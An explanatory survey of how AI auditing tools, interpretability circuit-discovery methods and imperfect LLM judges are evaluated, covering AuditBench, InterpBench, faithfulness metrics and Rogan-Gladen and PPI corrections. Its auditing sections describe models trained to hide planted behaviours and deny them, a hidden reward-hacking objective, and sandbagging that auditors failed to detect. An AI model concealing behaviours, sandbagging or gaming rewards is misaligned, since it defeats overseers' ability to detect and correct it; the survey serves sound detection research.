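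Whether finding a natural flaw should count as a success for a detector depends partly on what the detector is for. It needs to ignore natural flaws if a buyer wants to know whether someone has tampered with a model, but not if the buyer wants to know whether the model is safe to use.

### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

Entrants in backdoor contests usually have to determine whether a model has a trigger or what the trigger is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead ask auditors to describe a hidden behaviour in words. Their 14 behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models.

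The four ways combine two methods of planting with two methods of concealment. The researchers trained half of the models on transcripts of conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. Many of the models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used either supervised fine-tuning on examples of replies without a confession, or KTO, which also penalised replies that confessed.

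To confirm that a behaviour was present, they tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring it out, and a language model scored the responses. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. (Whether a model that hides a trained behaviour is being deceptive is a separate question.)

An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. If a judge model decided that any of the ten was right, the run was a success. The agent had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. These are some of the average success rates:

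| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and "honesty steering", which alters the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a tool that starts the model's replies for it in many different ways | 51.6% |
| Chat and a tool that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a tool that makes the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

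The best tool closes 35% of the gap between ordinary chat and 100%. The agent faced the same models with each tool, so this is good evidence that the tool helps on these models. The remaining 42 points are harder to interpret.

Some failures to find a planted behaviour are due to the auditing agent. In one case, the planted behaviour was cheating on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. A tool for reading the model's activations found a useful clue, features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of following it up. A more capable auditor might have succeeded with the same evidence.

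Ten guesses per run also make it difficult to choose a floor. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right by luck, at least one of the ten would be right about 40% of the time, which is more than the agent achieved with ordinary chat. The real chance may be much lower, since the agent doesn't get a list of the 14 behaviours, but sycophancy and self-promotion are obvious guesses. A good floor would be the success rate of an agent that makes its ten guesses without talking to the model.

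The score also has no penalty for wrong guesses, so an agent that reports one real behaviour and nine imaginary ones gets the same credit as an agent that reports only the real one. Those false alarms would matter to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Honesty steering can lead to such errors, since it often made models confess to misbehaviour they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

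Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that they didn't remove the quirks Llama already had, so an agent may find a real fault that they hadn't planted, which complicates the criteria for winning. An agent that uses all ten guesses on such faults has done useful work, but the run counts as a failure. One remedy would be to let the same agent audit the original Llama and have people check any fault it finds in both models. Confirmed faults could then get separate credit, and the main score would cover only the planted behaviour.

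The success rate depended at least as much on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour as on the tools. Averaged across tools, the rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model, trained on documents and then on examples of replies without a confession, and 22.2% for the hardest, trained on transcripts and then with KTO. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 added tools made the agent less successful, and none improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

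The plain-text tool, which performed best, found the behaviour about 85% of the time when the models had trained on documents. Its overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on models that had trained on transcripts. Both groups have the same 14 behaviours, so an evaluation that used only one group would give a very different impression of the tool.

### From planted behaviours to natural ones

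Developers want auditing tools to find behaviours that nobody planted. A tool may do well on planted behaviours because it detects traces left by the planting, and behaviours with a different origin might not have those traces.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on random web text and averaged the difference between the two versions' activations over the first few words. This difference pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. When they added the difference to a model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on documents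 about baking began something like a cake recipe when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

An AI agent with this information was much better at working out what a model had trained on:

| | Identified the general purpose | Gave a detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Agent with chat only and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

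Language models graded the answers here too. The agent with the activation differences still identified the general purpose of 82% of the models when it couldn't ask any questions.

The method found little or nothing when the researchers applied it to the kind of broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Training for a particular field, which is between broad and narrow, left weaker traces. A team that tested the method only on planted behaviours could therefore conclude that it reliably reveals a model's purpose, and then miss a behaviour that emerged from broad training.

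Some of AuditBench's successes may have depended on how the behaviours were planted. One planted behaviour is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The agent rarely discovered it through ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the model was reproducing the kind of conversations it had trained on. If a similar bias arose without training conversations about Anthropic employees, the tool might not expose it. The tool could still help with natural behaviours that come from a recognisable part of the training data.

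Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data makes the traces much weaker. One unrelated sample for every ten relevant ones already had a large effect. With equal amounts of both, none of their agents could reliably identify even the general purpose of the fine-tuning. This may help explain the differences within AuditBench, because half the transcripts were ordinary conversations without the planted behaviour. The two groups of models also differed in other ways, so the mixing may not be the main reason.

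However, mixing in unrelated data also made the models less likely to adopt the false facts, especially a small Llama model. Researchers who want a more realistic test can end up with a model that has barely learned the behaviour, and then a low detection rate could mean either that the tool is weak or that there is little to find. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the behaviour.

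Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, whereas a model that picked up an unwanted behaviour by accident might describe it when asked. The success rate on planted behaviours is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound on the success rate for natural ones.

Tests with human auditors have the same limitation. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise two auditing games, in which teams try to identify a planted behaviour without knowing what it is. In the first, by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking (getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted). With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Teams also can't play again once they know the answer, which is one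 reason researchers have turned to AI agents.

In the second game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in the same year, the planted behaviour was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Auditors who had access only to the models' inputs and outputs couldn't identify the sandbagging models. This failure is evidence about natural sandbagging, because it shows that a model can underperform without auditors noticing from its answers. The success in the first game is harder to apply elsewhere, since the teams may have relied on clues left by the planting.

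Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which way comes closest to a behaviour that arises by itself. This gives some protection against tools that work on only one kind of planted model. TrojAI's 2024 language-model round offered less protection, because the hidden test models came from the same production process as the training models. Its detectors scored perfectly on those test models, but some then struggled with backdoors that differed mainly in how often they worked.

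## Reference circuits as known answers in interpretability

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what the model does but not which of its parts do it. Interpretability methods search for those parts, and researchers often test a method by comparing the parts it finds with a reference circuit.

Given the text "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Each of the model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, which processes the information at each word separately. Later components read the output of earlier ones, and these connections, about 32,000 in total, are the edges of a graph. A circuit is a small set of components and edges that carries out a task.

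Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit for IOI by hand in 2022. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, describe a simplified version:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. S-inhibition heads pass this information to later heads. (The S stands for the subject, John.)
3. Name-mover heads raise the scores of the names in the sentence, except the repeated one, so "Mary" comes out ahead.

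The main tool for finding such circuits is activation patching. Researchers run the model on one prompt but replace one component's output with its output from a different prompt. If the model's answer hardly changes, the component probably isn't part of the circuit.

### Scoring a method against a published circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates this search with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the model's output. At each edge, it swaps in the signal from another prompt and measures how much the output probabilities change. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

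To test ACDC, the researchers treated each edge as a yes-or-no prediction and used circuits from earlier work as the labels. Sensitivity is the share of the reference circuit's edges that ACDC keeps, and the false alarm rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. They varied the threshold to draw a ROC curve and calculated the area under it (AUC).

One of the tasks was Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all in the published circuit, so its precision was 100%. Its sensitivity was probably much lower, since *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 235 edges in that circuit. The two papers give different counts for the IOI circuit, 1,041 and 963 edges, presumably because they divide up the model slightly differently.

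Circuit edges are rare, so precision can be low here, as it is for rare misbehaviour. A method that finds 80% of the 1,041 IOI edges with a false alarm rate of 1% also keeps about 310 edges outside the circuit, so its precision is 73%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, its precision is 35%.

Conmy and colleagues warn that their ground truth "is not 100% reliable". People found the circuits by hand and often reported gaps in their understanding, so the lists probably include some unnecessary edges and omit more important ones. If a fifth of the 1,041 listed edges didn't belong, the same number of true edges were missing, and these errors were random, a method that ranked every true edge above every other edge would have an AUC of only about 0.90 when scored against the list.

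The errors may not be random, however. The published circuits came from activation patching, the procedure ACDC automates, so ACDC may repeat some of the original researchers' mistakes and have them counted as correct. ACDC's settings can also lower its score. The IOI circuit includes "negative" heads, which make the right answer less likely. ACDC missed these when it judged edges by how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one.

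### Models with a built-in circuit

Researchers can avoid uncertain reference circuits by building a model around a known one. Tracr, a tool by David Lindner and colleagues, translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use. The circuit is certain, but the model is unlike those produced by ordinary training. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of its weights and activations are zero, and that it never stores several concepts in the same place, whereas trained networks seem to.

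Their benchmark, InterpBench, is a compromise. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on the simplified IOI circuit. The researchers made each one as follows:

1. They matched each component of the known circuit to a component of a new transformer, which also had spare components.
2. They trained the new transformer so that swapping in a matched component's output from another input changed the answer in the same way as the equivalent swap in the known circuit.
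3. They penalised the transformer whenever swapping the output of a spare component changed the answer.

In models trained with an earlier method that lacked the penalty, spare components often still affected the output. With the penalty, the 16 models in the main evaluation passed both kinds of swap test on every validation example. Their weights also look much more like an ordinary model's than Tracr's do.

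The benchmark showed differences between methods that had looked similar on hand-found circuits. ACDC clearly did better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradual optimisation to learn which components to keep. Edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly. It estimates the effect of every edge at once from the model's gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny internal changes. EAP-IG, a variant that averages gradients over several steps, performed statistically indistinguishably from ACDC.

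Some of these differences may come from how the models were made. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models passed every test. Small gradients would put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The models are also tiny, and each performs just one task. The IOI model has six layers with four heads each, while a full-size language model uses the same components for a huge number of tasks.

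Even the built-in circuits are open to doubt. In training, outputs were swapped between inputs, and swapping those of components outside the circuit didn't change the answer. When the researchers replaced these outputs with zeros instead, some of the components did affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits aren't entirely true, but the zero test may also be at fault, since many researchers consider it unreliable.

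*InterpBench* describes its benchmark as a worst-case test, reasoning that a method that fails on such simple models won't work on large ones. Results from another benchmark make this doubtful. For *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained their own model with a known IOI circuit and also tested methods on ordinary language models. Patching each edge separately and measuring the exact effect had an AUC of 0.28 on the built-in circuit, compared with 0.44 for random rankings. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, the same method narrowly came first by one of the measures described below. The researchers had to use fewer examples for this slow method, which may explain some of its uneven results.

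### Faithfulness scores

Evaluators can do without a reference circuit by testing whether the circuit that a method finds behaves like the whole model. They keep the signals inside the circuit, replace everything outside it, and compare the outputs. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (whole model − empty circuit)

Faithfulness is calculated from logit differences, which measure how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer to a contrasting prompt. The empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. If the logit difference is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8/3.5, or 0.8.

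This is the same calculation as the PGR, with the empty circuit as the floor and the whole model as the ceiling. The oracle is the model's own behaviour, which is available for any task. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative heads in IOI. Whether that's good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues use two metrics. Both cover circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them:

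- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1. Zero is best.

Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1 at almost every size, and another's have 1.2. The second method scores better on CPR (1.2 versus 1) because its circuits perform the task better, but worse on CMD (0.2 versus 0, where lower is better) because they don't behave like the model.

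Neither metric depends much on very small circuits, which are the easiest for people to understand. Both weight all circuit sizes from 0 to 1 equally, so circuits with more than half of the model's edges account for half of the area, and those with less than 2% of the edges account for only 2% of it. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 2% of the edges, and everything from 5% upwards, would have a CMD of about 0.03. Several of the best methods have that score for IOI in GPT-2 Small, where random circuits get 0.75. A score of 0.03 is therefore good evidence that a method ranks edges sensibly overall, but not that its smallest circuits work.

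### What replaces the rest of the model

Replacing the signals outside a circuit is called ablation. Researchers commonly replace them with zeros, their averages over many prompts, or the signals from one other prompt, which is called resampling.

The choice of replacement value can change how important a component appears. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but giving them the values they had on other capital questions made almost no difference. The neurons' values barely changed between questions, so setting them to zero removed a constant signal that the model relied on, and there was no sign that this signal contained information about any particular city. Twelve random neurons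 had no effect in either test, so a comparison with random neurons wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Joseph Miller and two colleagues reported in 2024 that changing the kind of ablation can also reverse the ranking of discovery methods, according to *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026). This may be because a method does best when its search uses the same kind of ablation as the test. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, Mueller and colleagues found that EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with signals from contrasting prompts, and 0.29 when it searched with averages. They expected this difference because their test also uses signals from contrasting prompts.

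### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Geng and colleagues tested how often the worse of two circuits with the same number of edges gets the higher faithfulness score. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the whole model's on 100 prompts. They then used 100 other prompts to measure how often each circuit gave the same answer as the whole model, always with resampling. (On Greater-Than, they instead measured how often the answer was a later year.) If the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the second set, they counted the pair as misranked.

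They took published circuits, removed some edges at random, and added the same number of others. They used no discovery method, so any misranking came from the score. On Greater-Than, the score misranked 4.4% of circuit pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zeros, which is no better than chance. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit averaged 26 points worse on the held-out prompts.

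They then compared circuits that four discovery methods had found for four tasks in pretrained language models. One of the methods, Edge-SP, applies subnetwork probing to edges. These are the shares of pairs that faithfulness misranked:

| Discovery method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
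| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The figures for resampling, from 13.2% to 24.4%, are less serious than they sound because the better circuit in the misranked pairs was ahead by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 points, or one or two answers on 100 prompts. Some of these reversals could be due to chance. Others may occur because the two measures count different things, since a small change in probabilities can change the top answer when two answers are nearly tied. The large losses under zeros are much harder to dismiss.

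Geng and colleagues argue that these misrankings happen because replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error appeared on both sets of prompts and the better circuit led by at least half a point. They then restored some of the original signals outside the two circuits and recalculated the scores. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

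This is good evidence that the replacement signals contributed to the errors. But the search had up to 50 attempts per pair, and the restored signals may have supplied information that a circuit couldn't compute. It would help to know how often the same search can reverse an initially correct ranking.

The held-out agreement score is itself a stand-in oracle. It measures behaviour, and as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can give the right answers without being the real mechanism. Their results probably include such circuits. In nine of the ten InterpBench models they included, which have built-in circuits, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the model more often, on average, than the built-in circuit did. For Docstring, a task about completing documentation for Python code, the published circuit agreed with the model only 34% of the time, and three of the four discovery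 methods did slightly better.

The agreement score also depends on resampling, which gives faithfulness measured by resampling an advantage in the comparison. Measuring agreement using zero ablation instead would probably have lowered the misranking rate for zero ablation. The results show convincingly that the two kinds of ablation give conflicting results on Greater-Than, but they can't by themselves establish which is closer to the true mechanism.

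### Faithful circuits with different parts

A circuit can match the model's behaviour and still have little in common with the published reference. Seth and colleagues measured both properties for six discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small, using their toolkit, CircuitKIT. They checked how many of the 15 heads in the published circuit were among each method's 15 top-ranked components:

| Method | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, zeros | Published heads found |
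|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |

In the patching column, the signals outside the circuit came from a contrasting prompt. EAP-GP is another variant of EAP. CD-T tracks how much each component contributes to the answer, and IBCircuit learns which components to keep. ACDC scored low partly because the test required a fixed number of components from every method, whereas ACDC normally determines the size of its circuit.

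EAP's circuit is perfectly faithful by the patching test, but it includes only nine of the 15 published heads. Overlap measures whether a method finds the parts that researchers have described, and faithfulness measures whether the parts it finds are enough to produce the behaviour. Scored on overlap alone, EAP would appear to have missed 40% of the answer, while a faithfulness score alone would not show that its circuit differs from the published one.

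CD-T is the extreme case, with the highest faithfulness of all when zeros replace the other components but none of the published heads among its top 15 components. Twelve of those 15 are MLPs, which can't count toward the overlap score because the published list contains only heads. The published heads may also rank below the top 15 in CD-T's circuit, in which case they would count toward its faithfulness score but not its overlap score.

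EAP could also be right to leave out some of the published heads. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small has backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the main ones. A circuit with different heads might therefore perform the same task.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

A reference that lists only one of several equally correct circuits is non-unique, much like a planted trigger when other strings have the same effect. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every possible circuit to find out how many can be equally correct.

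In one example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 for each of the 85 circuits. If a reference listed only one of these circuits, a method that picked among the 85 at random would match it about 1% of the time, even though every circuit it picked would compute XOR correctly.

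When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. The same might be true of language models, which have to do many things, but Méloux and colleagues couldn't count every circuit in a network of that size. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one answer.

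Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in five pretrained Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, for example by producing "D" after "A B C D ... A B C". For each model, they ran ACDC three times on prompts at each of four word-frequency levels and three times on a mixed set, which gave 75 circuits in total.

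The circuits differed a lot. In the largest model, two circuits for words of the same frequency shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, and circuits for different frequencies shared 36.6%. If two circuits are the same size, a 38.5% overlap means that about 56% of each circuit's edges are also in the other. So if an evaluator used one ACDC run as the reference for a second run on the same task with fresh prompts, the second would appear to miss about 44% of the circuit. This gives a rough comparison for EAP's 60% on IOI, although that figure is for heads rather than edges and comes from a different model.

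Despite these differences, the circuits seem to have worked in much the same way. Makou and colleagues began with the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five sets of prompts, then added the edges specific to one set. The added edges improved accuracy on the other sets 81% to 97% as much as on the set they came from. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The activations were also interchangeable between frequency levels.

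A test that can't detect separate mechanisms would give the same result, so the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. In the six models where direct tests confirmed that the rules used different components, their procedure detected the difference. This makes the main finding more convincing, at least for simple tasks and for differences large enough to affect whole edges. A second task, subject-verb agreement, produced a similar pattern.

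Other work suggests that a model can use different mechanisms for different prompts. Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues in which the circuits for individual IOI prompts fell into distinct families depending on the wording. The order of the names changes in those prompts, whereas the copying prompts differed only in their words. A reference circuit for "the IOI task" may therefore average over several mechanisms. Some of the differences between copying circuits, however, are noise from the search.

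One remedy for that kind of noise is to repeat the search and keep only the edges that most runs select. This raised the accuracy of the copying circuits by about 5 points. It also gives evaluators a more stable reference, though any mistake common to every run will remain in the combined circuit.

It's important to check which edges an evaluation keeps. Many studies keep all outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Reference circuits can also be unclear about which edges they include. InterpBench defines its circuits by components, so for one of its models, Geng and colleagues had to expand 30 listed edges to 587 to reproduce what the built-in circuit computes.

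Yavuz found alternatives at the level of neurons in three pretrained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions required two steps, such as naming the villain in the film whose main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they had when the model answered the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, so that it said "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons:

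| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 original answers the model was less sure of but only 4 of the 13 it was more sure of, although Yavuz chose the certainty cutoff after seeing some of the results. The counts cover only the 12 selected neurons, so there may be other subsets elsewhere in the model. These groups of neurons aren't complete circuits. Values from unrelated questions also weakened the original answer, so part of the groups' effect came from disrupting that answer.

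Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it's good enough for its purpose. To predict a model's answers, researchers can use any circuit that stays faithful on new prompts. But to remove a dangerous behaviour by disabling its circuit, they also need to know whether other components can take over, which they can't learn from one circuit's faithfulness or its overlap with a single reference.

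## Estimating true performance without a trusted oracle

Evaluators who know something about an oracle's mistakes can often estimate what the score would have been without those mistakes. The precision of the estimate depends on how much they know, which can range from exactly how often the oracle makes each kind of mistake to only the maximum share of its labels that could be wrong. All the methods in this section assume that each item has one right answer, so they can't help when two reference circuits are equally correct.

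### Known error rates: the Rogan-Gladen correction

Suppose a judge flags 12% of a model's outputs as bad. It has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. As with the jailbreak judges, the flagged rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen solved this equation for the true rate in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

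true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.85 = 8.2%

As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the formula fails when sensitivity equals 1 − specificity. The judge then flags bad and clean outputs equally often, so its flags give no information about which outputs are bad.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade other models. Their analysis implies that the judge in the example overstates any true rate below 33% and understates any rate above it. They also give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If the judge labelled 10,000 outputs, and people measured its error rates on 100 bad outputs and 100 clean ones, a simple version of the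 interval would run from 3.5% to 12.9%. About 96% of the variance comes from estimating the specificity, because most outputs are clean. Splitting the same 200 human labels into 20 bad outputs and 180 clean ones would reduce the margin of error from 4.7 percentage points to 3.7.

If the judge flags only 4% of the outputs, the formula gives −1.2%. The estimate is negative because a judge with a specificity of 0.95 is expected to flag 5% of outputs by mistake even if the model never misbehaves. The flag rate can fall below 5% by chance, or because the judge's specificity on these outputs is higher than 0.95. A specificity of 0.97 would make the estimate 1.1%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero, which is sensible, but a zero obtained this way doesn't mean that the model never misbehaves, since the upper end of the interval in this example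 is about 4%.

Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction is also useless if the judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge found no defects in a batch of conversations with an AI agent, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

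When misbehaviour is rare, evaluators have to know the false alarm rate precisely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of content that makes up 0.1% of a platform. A labeller with a recall of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would overstate its prevalence by 90%. The correction can remove this bias, but a sample of 1,000 clean items would contain only about one false alarm, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely.

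#### A safety benchmark that reports corrected rates

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) uses the same formula in a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies in language models. In one part, models respond to survey statements in their own words, and a response counts as authoritarian only if three judges agree. This rule keeps the false alarm rate at 0.03, but the sensitivity is only 0.38. The correction therefore divides by the difference, 0.35, so each percentage point in the flagged rate becomes almost three in the estimate.

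GigaChat, a Russian model, has a corrected rate of 79%, from a flagged rate of about 31%. Its 95% interval is 51.6% to 100%, and two other models also have intervals that reach 100%. The wide intervals reflect the panel's low sensitivity. The raw rates would have looked much more precise, but they could hardly have exceeded 38% even for a model whose every response was authoritarian.

The benchmark applies the same pair of error rates to every model, so the correction can't change the models' ranking. If the ranking is wrong because the judges miss more of one model's authoritarian responses than another's, it will still be wrong after the correction.

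#### When the judge's error rates differ between models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's scores with the same error rates for every model can make a comparison less accurate. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and Mistral Large judged their answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates increased the estimated deficit to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49 points.

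When the correction uses the same judge error rates for both models, it divides the raw gap between them by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was about 0.38 here. The judge had wrongly put Gemma behind because it was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and the division made that mistake almost three times as large. Using separate error rates for each model removed the bias, but the interval for the gap then ran from −64 to +53 points.

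A shared correction can mislead even when the data are consistent with the judge grading both models equally well. This happened on maths questions, where Gemma was truly 0.3 points ahead but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and weakening the claim when they are low or differ between the models.

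#### Certifying that a failure rate is low

Developers may need to show only that a failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into the rate at which the judge would flag outputs. With the judge from the first example, a 10% limit becomes a flagged rate of 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.10, or 13.5%. The observed flagged rate has to be far enough below this to keep the risk of wrongly certifying a model at about 5%.

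If the judge labels 10,000 outputs and the developers know its error rates exactly, a model passes with a flagged rate below 12.9%. If they estimate the error rates from 400 random outputs, 33 of them bad, the flagged rate has to be below 11.5%. A model with a flagged rate of 12% would pass in the first case and fail in the second. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the error rates the "oracle gap", since an oracle would know them.

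They also derive a formula for when a judge is worth using. By this formula, using this judge barely improves the test over the 400 human labels alone, however many outputs it labels. In their experiments, which included harmful replies from the SafeRLHF dataset, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually certified good models more often, but did worse than a test with known error rates.

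### A small trusted sample: prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It needs judge labels for a large set of outputs, and both judge and human labels for a small random sample of the same kind. The small sample shows how far the judge's average is from the human one, and PPI subtracts that difference:

true rate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate) on the small sample

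Suppose people label 400 outputs, with these results:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (36) | 32 | 4 |
| Clean (364) | 20 | 344 |

In this sample, 9% of outputs are bad and the judge flags 13%. If it flags 12% of another 10,000 outputs, the estimated rate of bad outputs is 12 + (9 − 13), or 8.0%. The standard error is 1.25 points, compared with 1.43 for the human labels alone.

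A weighted average of the PPI estimate and the human-only estimate can be more precise than either one alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this average is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. The best weights here are about 0.58 for the PPI estimate and 0.42 for the human-only estimate, which give an estimate of 8.4% with a standard error of 1.03 points. Human labels alone would need a sample of about 775 to reach the same precision.

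#### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this is close to the best a judge can do in many evaluations. They measure the correlation ρ between the human and judge labels. However many outputs the judge labels, it can increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

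No other unbiased method that uses only these two sets of labels can do better than this. In the example, ρ² is about 0.50, so the limit is a factor of about 2.

Their main theorem is that ρ² can't be more than 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, because its mistakes are at least as common as the failures it's supposed to count. In the example, the judge is right on 94% of outputs and the model behaves well on 91%, so the theorem doesn't quite apply, but even unlimited judge labels would reduce the number of human labels needed by only slightly more than a factor of two.

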